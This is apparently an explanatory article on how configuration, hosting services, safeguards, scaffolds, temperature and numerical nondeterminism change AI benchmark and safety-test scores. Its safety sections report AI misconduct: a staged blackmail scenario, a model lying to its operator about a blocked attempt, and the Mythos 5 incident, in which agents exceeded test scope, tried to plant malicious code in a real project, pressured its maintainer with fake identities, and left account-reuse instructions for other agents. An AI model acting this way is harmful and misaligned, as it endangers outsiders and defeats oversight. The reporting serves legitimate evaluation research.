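In August 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers reset its limits for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose settings that would not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. It also reached the cap on answer length, and the maintainers hadn't turned on a higher cap that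 might have helped.

With limits this generous, a slow or wasteful agent loses few points, so readers need the cost and running time as well as the score. Generous limits suit someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all. A company that pays for computing by the hour might learn more from a test with tighter limits.

The reset also means that scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable. The maintainers removed 8 tasks, repaired 19, and adopted a rule for numbering versions. When the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again. When the second changes, they can regrade the old attempts instead, and when the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

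### The same model on different servers

Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting services, averaging four runs for each combination of model and service and keeping everything else the same. The choice of service affected all five models' scores, though by different amounts.

Many of the differences came from how the services handled requests, not from the model's knowledge of science. Some services rejected requests after receiving too many. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before they reached the length limit. Several allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model needs room for more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on these questions, so Epoch AI had to drop the services that offered less.

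OpenRouter didn't pass on the reasoning effort setting correctly when it sent Epoch AI's requests to Amazon's cloud service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who used only that route might have wrongly reported that effort makes no difference to the model's performance.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This makes the gaps larger than they would be on its public benchmarking hub, where it normally resolves all errors before publishing a score. The test therefore measured how reliable the services were as well as how accurately they ran the models.

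The services ran GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Hosting companies often fix such bugs in the weeks after a release, but evaluators are in a hurry to publish during those same weeks, so an open model's first independent scores may be too low. The developer's own service can provide a reference score, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data security guarantees, which matter to an evaluator with secret test questions.

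All five models are now about a year old, and the services may have fixed these bugs. Evaluators still examine hosting, though. Artificial Analysis publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it extended to two more models in November 2026.

### Faults to remove and choices to report

A fault causes the model to run in a configuration the evaluator didn't intend. If the evaluator requests high effort and the service doesn't apply the setting, the result doesn't describe high effort, and nobody benefits from keeping it. Choosing between medium and max effort isn't a fault, because both scores are accurate and describe different uses.

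| Part of the configuration | Fault to remove | Choice to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | The service ignores the requested level | Default, maximum or several levels |
| Memory | A brief spike shuts down the container | How much memory the agent may use |
| Time | A service outage uses up the agent's time | How long the agent may work |
| Answer length | The service cuts answers off below its advertised limit | The limit itself |
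| Interface | Software that converts between formats loses a setting | The common format or the developer's own |

Anthropic's experiment offers a way to test whether a limit is part of a task's difficulty or only causes crashes. The evaluator relaxes the limit step by step and tracks both the failures and the score. If the failures fall and the score stays about the same, the limit was only causing crashes. If the score rises by more than the prevented failures could explain, the limit was part of the task's difficulty, and the evaluator has to decide how strict it should be.

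Removing faults from a benchmark matters even if it doesn't affect the ranking. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, yet the agents stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The faulty version was therefore adequate for a buyer comparing those agents, but it understated how much of the work they could do.

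Leaving out the broken tasks can change a model's score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% (if it failed all 23 missing problems) to 71.4% (if it solved them all).

Whether something counts as a fault can also depend on who uses the results. A researcher learns nothing about a model's scientific knowledge from rejected requests, but a company choosing a hosting service needs to know about them because they would affect its customers.

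How evaluators handle safeguards also affects scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the API, the model refused to answer. Evaluators could count the task as a failure or have Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. If it solved half of those, counting them as failures would lower the share of solved tasks by about 4 points. Either rule is acceptable, but the score with the fallback measures a service that combines two models, rather than Fable 5 and its safeguards alone. The top entry in the index, Fable 5.2, is labeled "Default Fallback", so its score of 65 may also include some answers from another model.

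## How configuration changes the results of safety tests

Some safety tests measure abilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the case for strong elicitation applies to them directly. Others measure tendencies, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, flatters its users or breaks rules to finish a task.

Elicitation means something different in safety tests than in tests of ability. If a better prompt helps a model solve an equation, the results from the old prompt understated the model's ability. But if an evaluator tells a model to reach its goal at any cost and the model then lies to someone, the instruction may have caused the lie. Reporting the highest rate of lying across all configurations wouldn't solve this problem, because an evaluator could get most models to lie by asking them to.

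For a tendency, the useful figure is usually how often the conduct occurs in real use:

R = Σ_s q(s) × r(s)

Here q(s) is the share of use in situation s, which includes the configuration, and r(s) is how often the model misbehaves in that situation. The formula has the same form as the weighted score for abilities, but the situations that matter most may be so rare that nobody knows their weights.

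Suppose a model deceives its user 40% of the time in a situation that comes up once in a million conversations, and never otherwise. A test with 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including that situation, so it would almost certainly measure a rate of zero. A test built around the situation would measure 40%. The rate in actual use is 0.00004%, which still means about 400 deceptions in a billion conversations.

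### The dispute over engineered scenarios

In a widely discussed blackmail test, a model works as a company's email assistant. Emails in the inbox show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. The instructions also encourage the model to work independently. Critics object that the evaluator has supplied the motive, the means and part of the encouragement, so the test may create the behaviour it measures. Different emails might produce a very different blackmail rate.

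The model may also notice that the scenario is staged, which can distort the result in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if real people could get hurt. One that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual.

Defenders reply that widely used models will eventually encounter almost every situation, so evaluators should look for harmful behavior where it is most likely. The forum post *the alignment problem is upstream of the model* describes a model that tried to get around a restriction and, when blocked, told its operator that the attempt had been an accident. According to the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), this happened in less than 0.0002% of completions, which could still mean up to 2,000 cases in a billion completions.

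Ordinary tests may also miss misconduct if a model waits for a good opportunity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. AISI wants better methods for finding failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

As critics point out, a percentage from an engineered scenario isn't an estimate of how often the conduct occurs in use. Such tests are still useful because a failure in a realistic scenario shows developers something to fix before users run into it. Evaluators can also change one part of the scenario at a time to find out what causes the conduct.

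### Answer formats and scaffolds

Configuration affects routine safety benchmarks too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,617 questions about four safety properties:

- sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear
- social bias
- truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions
- over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests

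Every model answered every question in four setups, for a total of 62,808 answers. The first was a plain API call, and the second was a ReAct loop without tools. In the third, a second copy of the model reviewed each answer as a critic. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split each task into parts, solved them separately and combined the results.

The share of safe answers was 72.8% with the plain call, 72.1% with ReAct, 72.2% with the critic and 65.5% with map-reduce. The lower map-reduce score may reflect a change in the task rather than less safe models. When the models split up a multiple-choice question, they almost never passed the answer options on to the subtasks. This left them working on an open question, but the software still scored most of the final answers as multiple choice.

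When Gringras tried a version of map-reduce that kept the options, 40% to 89% of the loss disappeared. The format change therefore probably accounts for most of the apparent scaffold effect, although the low end of that range is less than half.

In a separate experiment, five models answered the same 220 questions in both formats. Switching between map-reduce and a plain call typically changed results by less than 2 points when the format stayed the same, while changing the format had a much larger effect.

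| Test | Safe or correct answers, multiple choice | Safe or correct answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Open-ended questions raised the safety scores, so losing the answer options shouldn't by itself have lowered map-reduce's scores. The more likely cause is a mismatch between the question the models worked on and how the software marked their answers.

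Many of the bias questions don't contain enough information to answer them. Models pointed this out more reliably in their own words than by choosing "unknown" from the options. The open-ended score is probably more relevant for a chatbot, since users rarely supply a list of answers, but the multiple-choice score matters more for a company that uses a model to sort job applications into fixed categories.

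Sycophancy varied most across combinations of model and scaffold. All three scaffolds improved the average score by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But compared with a plain call, map-reduce raised the rate at which Llama 4 Maverick resisted the user's opinion by 18.8 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 16.8 points. A company that relied on the average would expect map-reduce to help slightly, but it could make the company's model much more sycophantic. The effect of question format also depended on the model. Open-ended questions raised Opus's score from 42.1% to 75.0%, but GPT-5.2's only from 57.1% to 60.0%.

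These results come from short questions, so they may not apply to agents that take actions. A configuration error also limited the scaffolds to 1,024 output tokens, half of what Gringras had planned, and may have cut off some longer answers.

### Instructions and sampling settings

A system prompt can change a safety result in ways the evaluator doesn't expect. The critic's system prompt contained instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or incorrect answers, which Gringras predicted would make the models refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal instead fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In all ten cases of a preliminary trial with GPT-5.2, a restrictive system prompt from a benchmark stopped the scaffold from working, so Gringras moved the benchmark's instructions into the user's message.

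Lowering the temperature can hide rare failures. Suppose the first token of a reply determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and at T = 1 the model complies 1% of the time. The odds of refusal are 99 to 1. Halving the temperature squares them to 9,801 to 1, so the model now complies about 0.01% of the time. With greedy decoding, the evaluator would see only refusals.

Real replies depend on many tokens, so the effect won't be this simple. But Gringras, like many evaluators, set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. People who use an API with its default settings often get a temperature of 1, so a test at temperature zero can miss failures that those users will sometimes see.

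### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

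AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. This was an engineered configuration for an ability test, but it revealed a tendency that AISI hadn't set out to measure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The 21% isn't a reliable rate even for this test, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

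AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or target outsiders, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed such instructions. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

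### What the replays showed about the model

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation to find out how much the model's conduct depended on the information it had. The simulation started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, from the summary that the scaffold had made to save space in the model's context. The researchers replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which the summary used for real people and systems, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

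Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The explicit instruction therefore made a far bigger difference than the facts about who would be harmed. An instruction in the system prompt might work better or worse.

The researchers also paused the task at the same point and asked the model directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for three of them it largely disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. These models could therefore score well on a question-based safety test that fails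 to show how they act during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret Mythos 5's conduct as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed toward the maintainer being simulated. They suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

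### What the incident shows about the product

How often a product causes this kind of harm depends on how often the model attempts it and how often the safeguards fail to stop it. AISI ran its tests with the safeguards off, so it measured only the attempts. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that this setup shows what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. Evaluators would need to run the same scenarios with the safeguards on to learn how many attempts get through.

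The test's relevance to a customer also depends on which product they have. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available model. AISI says the configuration it tested isn't commercially available, but the lack of those classifiers still makes the test more relevant to Mythos 5's invited customers than to Fable 5 users, especially if the invited customers give their agents internet access.

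There is little evidence about how often such conduct occurs elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search for incidents similar to four from another partner's cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no further cases as severe as those four. That suggests the conduct is rare, but such a review can miss cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

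### Why newer models scored better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, which probably made risky shortcuts more tempting. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

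| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
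| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might attack in an environment with fewer obstacles. It often continued the attack when it took over Mythos 5's half-finished run, although that test also counted preparations. A low score on a test of tendencies can therefore reflect a lack of ability or opportunity. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because it reached its context limit before the planned end of 153 of its 200 runs.

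The drop from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations with their data. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the later models could behave worse in real use than in these tests.

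Simulating the internet protected outsiders but made the tests less convincing to some models. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often on a real network than the 32% measured in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct in such runs as important evidence, because models can mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use showed signs that its models thought they were in a simulation.

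## Why the same configuration gives different answers

A model may attack in one replay of a scenario and stop in the next, even when the configuration is unchanged, so safety researchers replay a scenario many times. Answers to ordinary benchmarks vary in the same way, for two main reasons.

One reason is that the system deliberately chooses tokens at random at any temperature above zero. It makes these choices using a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the "seed".

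The other cause is numerical. The computer rounds as it calculates the probabilities, and the rounding can differ slightly from one run to the next. Greedy decoding removes the random draws but not these differences, so an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero and fixes the seed may still get different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draws, and that removing the numerical differences requires changes to the software that runs the model.

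### From rounding to a different word

A detailed explanation of the numerical differences comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025. It starts with how computers store numbers. The usual format, floating point, keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition can lose something, the order of the additions affects the total:

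(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register next to such a large number. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them in each order. It got 102 different totals.

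A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of the additions can change for the same prompt depending on how busy the server is. Servers process requests in groups called batches, because a graphics processor (GPU) works more efficiently that way, and the batches are larger when the server is busy. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can work through whole sums alone. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then combine their subtotals.

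The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the point where two greedy answers to the same question first differed. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have". Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so the rest of the answer could differ as well.

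### Why thread timing is not the main cause

Many people attribute the different answers to the GPU's parallel threads. According to this explanation, thousands of threads run at once and finish in an unpredictable order, so the numbers are added in a random order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example.

The account correctly describes the atomic add, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that running a language model normally involves no atomic adds, because programmers have found efficient ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

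A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore normally return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests, and the others change the size of the batch, so to the user the answer seems to vary at random. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested the two explanations directly. They ran each text alone twice and in a batch once, using the same model. The most likely token never changed between the two runs alone, but it sometimes changed in the batch.

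Thread timing still matters in some software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared several inference engines, the programs that run models, using greedy decoding and one request at a time. Over 12 runs, SGLang repeated its GPQA-Diamond score exactly for all five models, but vLLM's scores for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Differences in batch size can't explain that variation. The paper also found that in a third engine, LMDeploy, a race between threads determined which token was chosen when two tied exactly.

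### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and the answers split further as they went on.

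The company then made the calculations batch-invariant, meaning each sum adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This required changing three kinds of operation. The hardest to change was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. To add up 1,000 entries, ordinary software might divide them into four parts of 250, but the number of parts depends on how much work the GPU has. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, so the entries are always divided into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

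With these changes, all 1,000 answers matched, but generation was slower. In a separate test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and an unoptimised batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention program reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard version.

The developers of SGLang adopted the method within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But the method can slow down a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the server had to use the slower calculations for all 11, which cut its output by 56%.

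Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by calculating with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result. Two different types of processor produced identical results with this method.

### Number precision and reasoning models

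Storing numbers with more digits makes rounding errors smaller. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the first. FP16, also 16-bit, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the format matters for four small models. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 setups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

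| Model | Reasoning model? | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 |

The 9-point figure partly reflects the test's small size. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

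The text of the answers varied far more than the MATH500 score. In BF16, more than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers differed between setups at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write long answers, which have more chances for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities.

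These figures include differences between machines as well as between batch sizes, so they better reflect what happens when another laboratory repeats a test than when the same laboratory reruns it. The models are also small and now obsolete.

Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast as a compromise, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups.

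### Which tokens are at risk

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen prompts, using four models and four types of processor. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed.

The formula that turns raw scores into probabilities explains the pattern. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and rounding adds 0.1 to the gap between their raw scores. If they were tied, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, but if it already had 99%, it rises only to 99.1%. Rounding shifts raw scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities change noticeably only when the tokens are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues tested models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference. They suggest that an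 evaluator could estimate a test's sensitivity to rounding from the probabilities in a single run.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, with a very small model in FP16, moving from a single request to a batch of 32 changed the most likely token in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19%. The top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart in all 62 cases, but in only 4.3% of cases overall. On another GPU, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

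Small rates like these add up over a long answer. On school mathematics problems, a fine-tuned version of the model changed about 0.65% of its tokens when it moved from single requests to a batch of 32. The average answer had 119 tokens. If each token has the same independent chance of changing, the chance of at least one change is

1 − 0.9935^119 = 54%

and the measured share of answers that differed was 53.8%. At the same rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have less than a 1% chance of staying the same.

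A quick check can miss numerical differences caused by batch size, because they may appear only at some text lengths and batch sizes. With one model and GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences at any batch size with 512-token texts. At 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at 54% of the tokens, while a batch of 32 changed none.

Studies of batch size have reached different conclusions. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no relationship. They used different models, software and measures, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a particular batch size reduces variation.

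Fu and colleagues also warn that numerical differences can affect answers at temperatures above zero. These differences can change any single answer, but their effect on a score should usually be small. If rounding moves a token's probability from 50% to 52%, it changes about one draw in 50, whereas two independent draws would differ about half the time. Once a token changes, the rest of the answer is effectively a new random draw, which is also what sampling with a different seed produces.

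### Different text, similar scores

A change in the text of an answer often does not change the final answer. Verma tested prefix caching, in which a server saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This reuse can change the order in which the server adds numbers. With greedy decoding on 1,000 school mathematics problems, turning the cache on changed the text of 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers. But only 1.5% went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

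Large gaps between inference engines usually have causes other than numerical differences. Pape and colleagues found that one small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics in the reference engine and 61.9% in Ollama, with the same weights, prompts and greedy decoding. Ollama added a token at the start of the prompt and applied a default penalty for repeating words. Removing the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. Evaluators can correct such defaults once they know about them. The numerical differences that remained raised some scores and lowered others.

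Agents are more likely to give different results from the same configuration, because one different word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each model's suggested temperature and ten times at zero. The best and worst runs of the same setup scored 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores were no steadier at temperature zero, which only delayed the point where runs first differed, in one case from the 5th token to the 56th (medians across pairs of runs).

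In one task, an agent had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task. Rounding may not explain all the variation between agent runs, since tools can also respond differently or at different speeds.

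### Whether to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab considers numerical nondeterminism a flaw that engineers should fix. When runs repeat exactly, a programmer whose test fails after a code change can tell whether the change was responsible, and an evaluator who alters one word of a prompt can be sure that any difference in the answer comes from that word. Pape and colleagues accept that most services need the faster calculations, but want engine developers to offer a slower, repeatable mode for debugging and scientific validation.

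Exact repetition can also help training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to update the model. The two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch. It ran smoothly when the two programs calculated identical probabilities, and a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

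Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that a single fixed answer hides this range from evaluators while users still encounter it. For example, a greedy safety test can miss rare failures.

Their experiments are weaker than this argument. They tested 17 models on reworded versions of four language-understanding benchmarks, comparing one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers. Claude kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But voting used ten answers instead of one, which could explain the difference.

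Greedy decoding is separate from batch invariance. A server can sample at random and still reproduce its outputs exactly if both the seed and the calculations are fixed. *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to make the calculations repeatable, demonstrated this at a temperature of 0.6. For three models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens alone and in a batch of 32, although the outputs were at most eight tokens long. An evaluator with such a server could use 100 seeds to draw 100 different answers, and anyone with the same setup could reproduce each one.

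The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Joshi and colleagues accept exact repetition for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some kinds of training, but they oppose making it the normal goal for evaluation and everyday use. For most purposes they prefer stable probabilities, so that a model succeeds equally often each time someone repeats a test, or stable meaning, so that differently worded answers still agree. Verma draws a similar distinction and recommends that evaluators decide before they start which kind of repeatability they need. For example, a programmer tracing a fault needs identical tokens, while someone publishing a success rate needs only the rate to be repeatable.

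A result can be exactly repeatable without representing what users get. DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its suggested temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero in the same scaffold. A perfectly repeatable test at temperature zero would have understated what its users get by about 11 percentage points. For another model, Devstral 2, the two temperatures gave almost the same score in that scaffold, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction.

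A fixed seed has a similar limitation at higher temperatures. Ten runs with the same seed on a batch-invariant server would produce ten identical scores, as long as the tools and the test environment also behaved identically. The standard deviation would be zero, but the evaluator would have seen only one random draw, which might have been lucky. To measure how much the score depends on luck, the evaluator has to vary the seed between runs.

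## How many runs a result needs and what must be reported

Each extra run costs about as much as the first, so an evaluator has to decide how many are worth paying for. That depends on where the uncertainty in the score comes from. More runs reduce the uncertainty from the model answering the same question differently each time, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is often larger.

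### The arithmetic of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. A score can then be too high because the model's answers were lucky, or because the sample happened to suit the model. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

variance = (B + W/K) / n

B, the variance between questions, measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one question to the next. W, the variance within questions, is the average of r(1 − r) over all questions, where r is the model's true success rate on a question. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes zero, and one that it gets right half the time contributes 0.25. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically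 falls from the true one.

Suppose a model scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. In a single run every answer is either right or wrong, so B + W is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. If W is 0.06, B is 0.117.

| Runs | Standard error from varying answers | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
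| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |

Averaging eight runs removes most of the error due to randomness in the model's answers, but barely reduces the total error. Miller advises adding runs until W/K is much smaller than B. In this example, four runs bring W/K down to about an eighth of B, and further runs hardly help. Adding questions would help more, though someone has to write them. Asking 396 questions once takes as many answers as asking 198 questions twice, but the standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 2.7.

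Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider range of tasks it represents. A programmer who wants to know whether a software update changed the score on the same 198 questions can ignore the chance involved in choosing those questions, so eight runs give a standard error of 0.6 points. A company that wants to know how well the model answers science questions in general has to include that chance, which raises the standard error to 2.5 points. The larger figure assumes that the questions are a random sample, and no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative set.

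NIST's report AI 800-3 addresses the wider claim. It fits a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate "generalized accuracy" and each question's difficulty. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST notes that generalized accuracy can differ from accuracy on the benchmark itself and must be calculated separately.

### Margins that are too small

Evaluators often mistakenly treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. With more attempts per task, the incorrect figure keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the evaluator has still tested only 20 tasks.

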